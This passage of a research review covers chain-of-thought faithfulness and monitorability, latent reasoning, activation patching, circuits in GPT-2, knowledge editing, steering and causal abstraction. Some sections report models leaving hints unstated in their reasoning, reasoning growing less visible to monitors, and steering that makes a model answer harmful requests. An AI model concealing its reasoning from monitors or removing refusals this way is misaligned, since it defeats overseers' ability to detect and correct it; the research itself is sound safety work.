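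DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgment. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways and found that the definition alone can make a large difference. A keyword search gave 74.4%. Adding a panel of language models to judge the cases the search missed raised this to 82.6%. A single model, asked whether the text presented the hint as a reason for the answer, gave 69.7%.

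The methods differed most when the hint was an expert's opinion, where the panel method gave 97.3% and the single judge 53.9%. For example, a chain of thought might note that a professor favours B, include a plan to check, and then reach B by a strained argument. It would mention the hint without stating that the answer relied on it. The panel method ranked Qwen3.5-27B first of the 12 models, while the single judge ranked it seventh. A rise from 39% to 74.8% between two studies is therefore not evidence that models now disclose their reliance on hints more often.

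It is also uncertain which answers the hint caused. Young ran each question once without a hint, but adding any sentence to a prompt can change an answer. A control with an irrelevant sentence would show how often this happens. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) analyses a related quantity, causal recall, roughly the share of cue-caused answers that a reader of the text would catch. Under its assumptions, one measured detection rate is only an upper bound on causal recall, and the paper also derives a lower bound. The two bounds can lead to different conclusions on individual tasks.

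Even a perfect score would cover only the cues the experimenter thought to plant. The loan applicant's file contains hundreds of details that might have influenced a model, and nobody has tested most of them.

### Changing the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues tested a chat model with 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice tasks. They collected 100 chains of thought for each question, cut each chain off after each sentence in turn, and asked for an answer based on what remained. If the answer no longer changed after the first sentence, the later sentences did not determine it.

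The researchers also inserted errors into the model's reasoning. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the answer is 0.30 × 0.24 = 7.2%. The researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning and let the model continue. Although 24% was still in the question, the model used 20% and calculated 6%. That was not among the options, and the model chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%.

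The chain of thought changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Without any reasoning, the model got 96% of the easiest science questions right, compared with 28% of the algebra problems. The tasks ranked in almost the same order when errors were inserted into the reasoning as when it was cut short.

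Lanham and colleagues made two further edits to a model's chain of thought to find out how it helps. Replacing the reasoning with a string of dots gave no gain in accuracy, so the benefit did not come merely from the extra computation involved in processing more text. Accuracy hardly changed when another model paraphrased the reasoning, so the benefit did not depend on information hidden in the exact wording either.

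Stated reasoning may be accurate even if no edit to it changes the answer. The network may have computed the same steps internally and written them down correctly, without the text affecting the answer. If an edit does change the answer, the text influenced the answer but may still leave out other causes. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether any chain of thought matches the model's internal process without independent access to that process.

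They also found that, on seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion weights more often than those of a model with 175 billion. This suggested that more capable models depend less on the reasoning they write. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) retested the finding on other model families and identified a problem with the measure. A weak model may choose option A whatever the question, so its answer stays the same with or without reasoning, and the measure counts this as ignoring the reasoning. After the researchers corrected for such habits, small models looked much less likely to ignore their reasoning, and the measure closely tracked accuracy.

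### Tasks too hard to do without writing

In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) avoided some of these difficulties by using a task in which every correct step is known. Four boxes hold the letters A, B, C and D. The model receives a list of swaps and writes down the arrangement after each one. Suppose the first swap exchanges the letters in boxes 1 and 2, giving BACD, and the second exchanges those in boxes 3 and 4. Xin replaces BACD in the model's text with another arrangement, such as CABD. A model that relies on the text continues to CADB, while one that ignores it and works from the original list gives BADC.

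The smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion weights, followed the edit 16–18% of the time, while the largest, with 14 billion, followed it 97–100% of the time. Small models often make mistakes in tracking the letters even without the edit, which explains part of the difference. But when the smallest models' own steps had been correct, they still followed the edit only 39–44% of the time. Models hardly ever returned to the true arrangement.

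This is the opposite of the trend Lanham and colleagues found, and task difficulty probably explains the difference. When Xin asked for the answer alone, every model that could do the task in writing fell to chance (one in 24) with four or more swaps. These models had to use the text as working memory. With only two swaps, the largest Qwen3 model was right 58% of the time without writing anything, and Xin expects models to eventually rely less on the text for such short problems. The evidence comes from one artificial task and fairly small models. A model that follows an edit to its text may also be doing other computation in parallel.

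These results support a less pessimistic reading of the cue tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that most safety analyses don't need a complete account of every step. It suggests treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad for tasks that take memory or planning. Using a hint takes very little work because the model only has to copy a letter. A model that omits the hint may still have to write out a long calculation or a multi-stage plan, and a developer looking for dangerous plans mainly needs to see that reasoning. OpenAI likewise holds, in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, that reading a model's reasoning can reveal misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only its actions and outputs.

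*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures monitorability in two ways, using difficult tasks that the model solves. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output. The paper distinguishes both from faithfulness, because the network may not have used the argument in the text, even if that argument is clear and sufficient.

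The reply is weaker for an applicant who wants to know why a model refused her loan. A model can probably reject an application without writing out any reasoning, so an improper influence, like the hint, need not appear in the text.

Models also need written reasoning for fewer tasks than before. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two indirect indicators of monitorability: how well models reason without writing, and how far they can control what their reasoning text contains. Models reason better without writing if their initial training leaves them with lower perplexity, meaning that they predict text more accurately. Some changes of architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase models' control over their reasoning text. The researchers call both indicators imperfect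 but expect chains of thought to become less informative as models grow more capable. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (5 December 2026), the pseudonymous draganover collected further evidence for the link between perplexity and unwritten reasoning and urged all leading developers to publish their own figures.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warn in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that rewarding a model during training for how its reasoning looks might make that reasoning a poorer guide to its decisions. Rewarding only the final output could have a similar effect, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the output.

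### Reasoning in hidden states

Some experimental models, called latent reasoning models, reason without words. After each step, they feed their own activations back in as the next input, whereas an ordinary model feeds in the word it has just chosen. They write their answer after a fixed number of these hidden steps, or "latent thoughts".

Researchers had decoded latent thoughts, the activations that some models feed back into themselves as input, and found what looked like reasoning. The latent thoughts in a model called Coconut seemed to explore several routes through a graph at once, and those in another, CODI, seemed to contain the intermediate results of a calculation. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained small versions of both models and compared them with a control that had Coconut's training schedule but used learned placeholders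 instead of fed-back activations. The control showed the same search pattern as Coconut, and its placeholders yielded correct intermediate results more often than CODI's latent thoughts did. The patterns therefore cannot show that feeding activations back produces the reasoning.

Aswal and colleagues then removed the hidden steps from the trained models and measured accuracy again. They included a variant of Coconut with a partly shuffled training schedule.

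| Model | Graph task | Graph task, steps removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, shuffled schedule | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Placeholder control | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Coconut needed its latent thoughts for arithmetic but not for the graph task, where the apparent search had been found. The shuffled variant did better at arithmetic without them. However, a step may still influence a model's answer even if the model can do without it. On the graph task, Aswal and colleagues found that strongly amplifying the parts of Coconut's latent thoughts to which its output was most sensitive changed significantly more answers than amplifying random parts. They conclude that latent thoughts are "hidden computation, not hidden explanation", and that working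 out what they do requires matched controls and interventions on the activations. The models were small, and each was trained for a single task. Such strong interventions may also push a network into states it never reaches in normal use.

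## Which internal parts of a network cause its output?

Researchers can test whether an answer depends on a model's hidden reasoning steps by deleting them, and they can run the same kind of experiment on much smaller parts of a network. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each word, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. In each layer, several attention heads copy information from earlier words to the current one, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the numbers for each word separately. After the last layer, the network computes a score called a logit for every word in its vocabulary and converts the logits to probabilities. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads, and a researcher may want to know which of these 144 heads cause a particular answer.

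### Total, direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis separates a cause's direct effect from its indirect effects through other variables, called mediators. Suppose a drug for a disease gives some patients a headache, and the aspirin they take for it also affects the disease. The drug then affects the disease both directly and indirectly, with the aspirin as a mediator. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated a network's attention heads and neurons (the single numbers in its activations) as mediators between its input and its output.

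Let Y(x, z) be the output for input x when the mediator has the value z, and let z(x) be the value the mediator takes in an ordinary run on x. Changing the input from x to x′ then has three effects:

total effect = Y(x′, z(x′)) − Y(x, z(x))

direct effect = Y(x′, z(x)) − Y(x, z(x))

indirect effect = Y(x, z(x′)) − Y(x, z(x))

The direct effect is the change in output when the input changes but the mediator keeps its old value. The indirect effect is the change in output when the input stays the same but the mediator takes the value it would have had if the input had changed.

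In the earlier toy network, H = max(0, a − b) and Y = b + H. When a is 5, raising b from 3 to 4 leaves the output at 5, so the total effect is 0. If H were held at its original value of 2, the output would rise to 6, a direct effect of +1. If b stayed at 3 and H were set to its new value of 1, the output would fall to 4, an indirect effect of −1. The input b therefore affects the output by two routes, and the two effects cancel.

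The direct and indirect effects do not always add up to the total effect. Suppose the mediator z copies x, and the output is 1 if either x or z is 1. Then the total, direct and indirect effects of raising x from 0 to 1 are all 1. If the output is instead 1 only when both x and z are 1, the total effect is still 1, but the direct and indirect effects are both 0.

Vig and colleagues measured gender bias in GPT-2 as the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". After "The nurse said that", these probabilities were 3.1% and 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They expressed effects as proportional changes in this ratio, so the total effect was 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93. To find a neuron's indirect effect, they kept the word "nurse" but set the neuron to the value it had when the word was "man".

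Over 2,873 sentences, the average total effect in GPT-2 small was 112, compared with 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the bias came from training. Changing about 4% of the neurons was enough to reproduce the full effect. The effects of changing neurons one at a time added up to only 4, so the neurons worked mostly in combination. In a related test of attention heads, which used sentences about two people, changing 10 of the 144 heads had the same effect as changing all of them. Unlike the neurons' effects, the heads' separate effects added up to nearly their joint effect.

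Changing the word to "man" makes "he" the correct pronoun, so the neuron result doesn't separate a stereotype about nurses from ordinary knowledge of grammar.

### Activation patching

Most later work uses a version of the indirect effect called activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it with a pair of prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experiment has three runs:

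1. Run the model on the first prompt (the *clean* run) and store its activations.
2. Run it on the second prompt (the *corrupted* run) and record the output.
3. Run it on the second prompt again, but replace the activation of one component with its stored value from the clean run.

The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Suppose it is 3.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the corrupted run and 2.0 after patching one attention head. The model then favours Paris by about 20 to 1, Rome by 2.7 to 1, and Paris again by 7.4 to 1. The share of the difference that the head restores is

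(2.0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 3/4 = 75%

The researcher repeats the third run for each component of interest. The shares need not add up to 100%. For example, if one head passes the landmark's identity to another, patching either may restore the whole difference.

The pair of prompts determines which components the experiment can find. Both prompts here ask for the location of a landmark, so a component that detects this kind of question has nearly the same activation in both runs. Patching it has little effect on the output, even if the model could not answer without it.

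The researcher also has to choose the size of the component. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) compares whole layers, attention heads, neurons and directions (weighted combinations of neurons). Researchers can test each neuron in turn, but n neurons form 2ⁿ groups, which is usually too many to test them all. Directions often match human concepts better than neurons do, but finding them requires an additional tool, such as a trained classifier.

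### A circuit in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out much of how GPT-2 small completes a text like "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, Mary. The model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The attention heads that Wang and colleagues identified became the standard example of a circuit, a part of a network's computation graph said to be responsible for a behaviour.

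Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with path patching, which changes what a head contributes to chosen later parts of the network and leaves its other routes unchanged. Three "name mover" heads had the largest positive effect on the output. These heads gave 59% of their attention to Mary on average and copied the name they attended to. Four other heads steer that attention away from John, and these four depend on heads that detect a repeated name. Together, the heads find the names in the sentence, drop the one that occurs twice and output the other.

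The whole circuit has 26 heads. With all other heads knocked out, the model kept 87% of its logit difference. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, as this account holds, repeating Mary as well should confuse it. When the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred John 23% of the time. With an additional sentence about John, the figure was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

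The explanation covers only attention heads. The model still worked when the researchers knocked out almost any single MLP, but it failed when they knocked out all the MLPs after the first layer. They did not work out what those MLPs contribute.

### Choices that change the answer

Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 to locate facts, corrupts a prompt by adding random noise to the numbers that represent its subject. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in a similar subject. In GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in the effect of the MLPs around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak from swapping. On the indirect-object task, noise also disrupted the name movers, which then split their attention almost evenly between the two names. Restoring the four heads that control this attention recovered the full logit difference after a swap, but only about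 half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swaps, which keep the input similar to the model's training text.

Patching can also run in the opposite direction, with corrupted values damaging a clean run. The two directions find different things when parts work together:

| | Restore one part in a corrupted run | Damage one part in a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two parts is enough | Full effect | No effect |
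| Both parts are necessary | No effect | Full effect |

A researcher who knocks out a component has to replace its output with something else. Setting the output to zero may be too drastic. If a head's output always lies between 9 and 11, later parts of the network may rely on a value near 10, and a zero disturbs them even if the variation carries no information. Replacing the output with its average avoids this. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, so they used averages over similar sentences with three different names. Averages over the original sentences would have preserved the information they wanted to remove, which was that one name occurs twice. A third option, resampling, copies the output from another prompt. The network really does produce this value, but the results depend on which prompt is chosen, so the researcher has to average over many.

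The measure of success also affects which parts a test identifies. GPT-2 small has two "negative name movers", heads that lower the score of the right name. After a swap, the model gives the right name a probability of only about 3%, so these heads can lower it by about 3 percentage points at most. Zhang and Nanda missed one of them when they measured probability but found both when they measured the logit difference. The logit difference also doesn't change when a head raises every name's score equally.

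Running the network once for each component is slow in a large model, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients. Attribution patching multiplies the change in an activation by the slope of the output at the activation's corrupted value. This works badly if the slope changes between the corrupted and clean values. Suppose the output is max(0, z), with z = −1 in the corrupted run and z = 3 in the clean run. The true effect is 3, but the slope at −1 is zero, so the estimate is also zero. Measuring the slope at five evenly spaced points between the two values gives 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Multiplying the average, 0.8, by the change of 4 gives an estimate of 3.2.

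### Redundancy and self-repair

If either of two heads is enough to produce an answer, removing one changes nothing, and tests that remove heads one at a time will miss both. Wang and colleagues found such a case when they knocked out all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads began copying the name. They included the eight strongest of these backups in their circuit.

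They also proposed a stricter test called completeness, which requires a circuit to keep matching the model when the same heads are removed from both. Their circuit failed this test, as a search found sets of heads whose removal opened a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the model, or 87% of the original logit difference. Yet a smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, had matched the intact model more closely than the full circuit did, with a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.46. A close match on ordinary runs is therefore poor evidence that a circuit includes everything relevant.

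Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-weight model trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with values from other prompts. They then compared each layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the top word's logit while all other layers stay the same. The total effect is the change in the logit when later layers can respond to the replacement.

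For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be larger because damage to one layer should also disturb the layers after it. Replacing an attention layer's output made a later attention layer contribute more than before. It also made some late MLPs, which normally lower the top word's logit, lower it less. At middle layers, these two reactions together made up for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, a layer that directly adds 2 to the logit would appear to add only 0.6 when its output is replaced.

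As with the latent thoughts, a part the network can do without may still have contributed to the output when nothing was removed. McGrath and colleagues even think that more important parts are more likely to have backups. They leave open whether the original layer or the parts that would have replaced it should be called responsible for the output. It is also unclear why training produces backups for damage that never occurs in use. They conjecture that training itself sometimes breaks parts of the network, which would make backups useful.

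### Where a fact is and where to change it

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, which is meant to show where a network stores a fact, to choose the layer for ROME, a method that edits one weight matrix in an MLP to make the model give a new answer. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing helps predict where edits succeed, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. For each fact, they measured both the tracing effect and the success of a ROME edit at several layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

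This first result is weaker than it sounds, because ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these conditions, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points.

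They suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers have added to the running list of numbers. A fact could then be stored in some layers and edited successfully in many others. Tracing may correctly identify which activations carry the fact without showing which weights are best to change.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) replies that common localisation methods choose the wrong components. It distinguishes components that look up facts about a subject from those that extract the relevant fact for the output. Causal tracing and attribution patching select a larger share of the extraction weights, which makes edits less robust. On this view, localisation can help if it finds the lookup components.

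Later results vary by model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in missing words in any order. Across layers, the correlation between tracing effects and editing success was 0.98 in one model, LLaDA, and 0.33 in another, Dream. Even the LLaDA result is compatible with the findings of Hase and colleagues, who compared individual facts, because tracing might identify good layers on average without showing where to edit any particular fact.

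*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) tested whether localisation helps when training AI agents on corrections of their mistakes. In a Qwen model, training only the layers identified by causal tests changed 3.3 million parameters instead of 15 million. The agent needed slightly more correction afterwards than with unrestricted training (0.225 against 0.205 on the paper's scale), but it lost less of its existing good behaviour. Results were mixed across five model families.

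### Steering

Steering changes a model's behaviour without editing its weights. The researcher first finds a direction v, for example by taking the average activations on prompts that the model refuses and subtracting the average on prompts that it answers. While the model runs, a multiple of this direction is added to the activations h at some layer:

h ← h + αv

With a large enough α, the model may refuse harmless requests, and with a negative α it may answer harmful ones.

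Such control does not show that the model itself uses v to represent harmfulness. Suppose the later layers produce a refusal whenever h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. On ordinary prompts, h₁ is 2 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, while h₂ is always 0. Adding 2 to h₂ makes the model refuse everything, although h₂ carries no information in normal use. Copying values that the model actually produces is more informative. Copying h₁ from a harmful prompt into a harmless one causes a refusal, while copying h₂ has no effect. Researchers can extend such swaps to test a whole hypothesised algorithm.

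Steering can also fail where localisation succeeds. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examines sign errors in mathematics in five models. In each, a single direction at a few late layers determines whether the model writes a minus sign. Yet the success rate of the same intervention at those layers ranged from 4% to 93% across the models, a spread the researchers had predicted. In some models, several parts write the sign redundantly, or later layers undo the change. The direction also represents "minus" rather than "wrong sign", so it does not show which answers need correcting.

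Joshi and colleagues note that even when a classifier reads a concept accurately, steering a model along the classifier's direction can also be unreliable. Someone who wants to control a model therefore has to test whether the control works on the kinds of prompts where it will be used.

### Comparing methods on a benchmark

With so many choices, researchers needed a common way to compare methods for finding circuits. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, fixed the tasks, the prompt pairs and the scoring. Each method ranks the connections between a network's parts. The benchmark keeps the highest-ranked share k of the connections and replaces the activations passing through the others with values from the paired prompt. The score of the resulting circuit C is

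f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

where m is the logit difference, N is the whole network and ∅ is the network with every connection replaced. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the network. The benchmark then averages |1 − f| over circuits of all sizes, from k = 0 to k = 1. The table shows this average distance for several methods on three combinations of task and model, and lower is better.

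| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run |
| Gradient at one point | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| The same, with average values as replacements | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Gradients at several points | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

Taking gradients at several points worked best overall. Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen-2.5, even though the gradient methods only approximate it. Exact patching is so slow that the researchers ran it on fewer examples. It also tests each connection separately, which may not predict what happens when many are removed together.

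The distance is not very sensitive to failures in small circuits. If every circuit with less than 1% of the connections scored 0, this would add only about 0.01 to the distance, because such circuits cover 1% of the range of sizes. A method with a distance of 0.02 could be useless for finding the small circuits that people can understand. A low distance also does not rule out other circuits that match the network equally well.

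*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a follow-up competition in which three teams entered eight methods. One team removed connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. On the indirect-object task, its distances (lower is better) were 0.02 for GPT-2 small and 0.01 for Qwen-2.5, but on multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1 its distance was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for the simple gradient method. Another team averaged the rankings of several methods and reduced the best distance for Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions from 0.05 to 0.04.

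The averaging team made a larger gain on the benchmark's other measure, the average of f itself. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, it scored 2.43, against 1.85 for gradients at several points and 2.30 for exact patching. Scores above 1 mean the circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the whole network does, which can happen if they leave out parts that reduce that preference. Such circuits help find the parts that support an answer, but they do not describe how the whole network behaves.

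### Circuit tracing in larger models

The benchmark's largest model has 8 billion weights, and its tasks have short, predictable answers. In 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced circuit tracing and applied it to a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first trained a substitute for the model's MLPs that consists of millions of "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many have a recognisable meaning. They then computed how strongly the features active on a single prompt influence one another and the output, and drew the strongest influences as a graph.

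On a prompt for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from features for Dallas to features for Texas, and from there to "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with features for California changed the model's answer to "Sacramento". This result supports the claim that the model identifies the state as an intermediate step.

The researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In a smaller test model with 18 layers, the substitute predicted the same next word as the original only about half the time. Each graph therefore includes error terms, which make up the difference but have no interpretation. The original method also takes the attention patterns as given. For the sentence about Mary and John, it could show that information about Mary reached the output, but not why the name movers attended to Mary instead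 of John.

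## How can one test that a network implements a given algorithm?

When Ameisen and colleagues swapped Claude's Texas features for California ones, they tested one step of a possible algorithm on one prompt. A researcher who claims that a network follows an algorithm should be able to predict the network's output on any input when one of the algorithm's intermediate results changes. Causal abstraction defines mathematically when such a claim is true, and researchers have built several tests on this definition. The tests can succeed for the wrong reasons, and it is hard to tell when they do.

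### Intervening and translating in either order

The claim that higher interest rates reduce inflation leaves out every individual purchase, yet it can still be true or false of the economy. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) compares neural networks to economies in this respect. An algorithm describes a network with far fewer variables than the network has activations, and a test must establish whether it describes the causal relationships correctly.

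Both the network and the algorithm are causal models, so we can intervene on either. Comparing them takes two maps. The map τ translates a state of the network, meaning all its activations, into values for the algorithm's variables. The map ω translates an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. We can intervene on the network, run it, and translate the final state. Or we can translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm with it. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if both orders give the same result for every intervention under consideration. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write this as

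τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

where L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network, and Run computes the values of all variables. Interventions on the inputs count as well, so the two must also give the same answers on ordinary inputs.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation does not specify where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. A *constructive* abstraction does, by assigning each variable its own group of activations. Geiger, Harding and Icard build a small example by hand. The network receives two pairs of bits and computes whether both pairs match or both differ. The algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second, and compares the two results. For the first pair, the network computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), which are equal only if the bits match. Together, these two activations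 hold the result of the first check. The map reduces them to a yes or no and discards which bit was larger.

### Swapping an intermediate result

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and a researcher thinks it first computes S = a + b, stores S in a particular activation, and then adds c. She can test this with an interchange intervention. She runs the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), but sets the activation to the value it takes on a source input, (4, 5, 6). S is 3 for the base and 9 for the source, so the output should change from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. This is ordinary activation patching, except that the algorithm predicts the exact result of each swap.

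An output of 12 rules out some alternatives. If the activation held only a, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if it held the full sum, the output would be 15. But 12 does not show that the activation holds a + b. Each number in the source is 3 larger than in the base, so swapping the sum of any two of them gives 12. The source (4, 7, 10) distinguishes the three possibilities:

| The activation holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 7, 10) |
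|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 14 |
| a + c | 12 | 16 |
| b + c | 12 | 18 |

A researcher therefore has to run many swaps with well-chosen inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts:

IIA = (1/N) Σ [ network's output after swap k = algorithm's output after swap k ]

where the bracket is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they do not.

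The score can be misleading if many swaps should leave the output unchanged. Mueller and colleagues test for a variable that records whether to carry the one in two-digit addition. If the base is 17 + 25, which requires a carry, and the source is 30 + 47, which does not, the swap should change the answer from 42 to 32. But two random sums have the same carry about half the time, and an intervention that did nothing would be right in all those cases. Mueller and colleagues therefore draw half of their pairs at random and choose the other half so that the answer has to change, which lowers the score for doing nothing to about 25%.

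If the score is 95%, one could raise it to 100% by adding the network's remaining errors to the algorithm as exceptions. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the simpler algorithm may still explain more, and that we can then describe the network as sometimes getting an intermediate result wrong.

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests a hypothesis about what information a network ignores. Suppose the hypothesis is that an activation affects the output only by carrying the value of a + b. Its value for the input (1, 2, 3) should then be interchangeable with its value for (0, 3, 8), because a + b is 3 in both cases. The researcher makes such replacements throughout the network and measures how much of its performance remains. If the activation also carried information about c that later layers use, the output would change and the hypothesis would fail.

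### Learning where a variable is

In a trained network, there may be no single neuron that holds S. Suppose two neurons compute

h₁ = 0.8S − 0.6c and h₂ = 0.6S + 0.8c

and the output is 0.2h₁ + 1.4h₂, which works out to S + c. With the base and source from before, (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), swapping h₁ gives an output of 6.6 and swapping h₂ gives 14.4. Neither is 12. But the combination u = 0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂ equals S, and v = −0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ equals c. Going from h₁ and h₂ to u and v is a rotation of the axes. If the researcher rotates the activations, swaps u, and rotates back, the output is 12.

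Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds such rotations by training. The researcher picks a layer and the number of dimensions the variable may occupy. Starting from a random rotation, the program performs swaps, compares the network's outputs with the algorithm's predictions, and adjusts the rotation to reduce the difference. The network's weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures interchange intervention accuracy on pairs not used in the search.

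On a version of the task with two pairs, Geiger and colleagues could not match the algorithm's variables to groups of neurons in a trained network, but found the variables after a rotation. In an early application to a larger model, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) studied Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion weights, as it judged whether a price lay between two amounts. They found directions for two yes-or-no variables, one for each amount, which the model appeared to combine into its answer. The match held when they changed details of the inputs and instructions.

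### The subspace illusion

DAS searches for a direction that makes the swaps succeed, but the network may not use that direction. Makelov, Lange and colleagues showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2024) how a swap can work through a pathway that is dormant in ordinary runs.

An example is a network with three activations, h₁, h₂ and h₃. For an input x, they equal x, 0 and x, and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. Since h₂ is always 0, the output equals h₃, which is x. The activation h₁ also varies with the input, but it has no effect on the output. We call h₂ dormant because it is 0 for every input, even though changing it would change the output.

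We can swap the component along the diagonal direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ from a source with x = 5 into a base with x = 1. The two inputs differ along the diagonal because h₁ differs. The swap changes h₁ and h₂ equally, so the base's activations go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as the source's. The direction therefore seems to hold x, although the swap did not change h₃, which the network actually uses.

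*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) summarises the dispute that followed. Makelov and colleagues considered such directions unfaithful because they rely on the null space, the set of changes that do not affect the output. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that a variable the network really uses may also lie at an angle to the null space.

The adding network supports this reply. Suppose it holds S and c in two activations and outputs their sum. Changing S from 3 to 9 changes the activations by (6, 0), which equals (3, 3) plus (3, −3). The second part does not affect the sum, so half of the change lies in the null space, even though the network does compute S. A better warning sign in the illusion is that h₂ becomes 2, a value it never has on ordinary inputs. In the adding network, by contrast, the swapped state is (9, 3), which the input (4, 5, 3) also produces.

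### With unrestricted maps, any algorithm fits

The definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be a rotation, and rotations may miss real variables. Some small networks trained to repeat sequences, for example, store which symbol occurred in the direction of a vector and its position in the sequence in the vector's length. It would seem sensible to let the search use more flexible maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any invertible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs the task. The theorem covers interventions that copy values from other inputs, as interchange interventions do, and it has five assumptions:

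- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
- The network is large enough, and has enough layers, to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

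Sutter, Minder and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable. They prove that the second almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, if one ignores rounding error. The third can fail in theory, although language models seem able to produce every word in their vocabularies.

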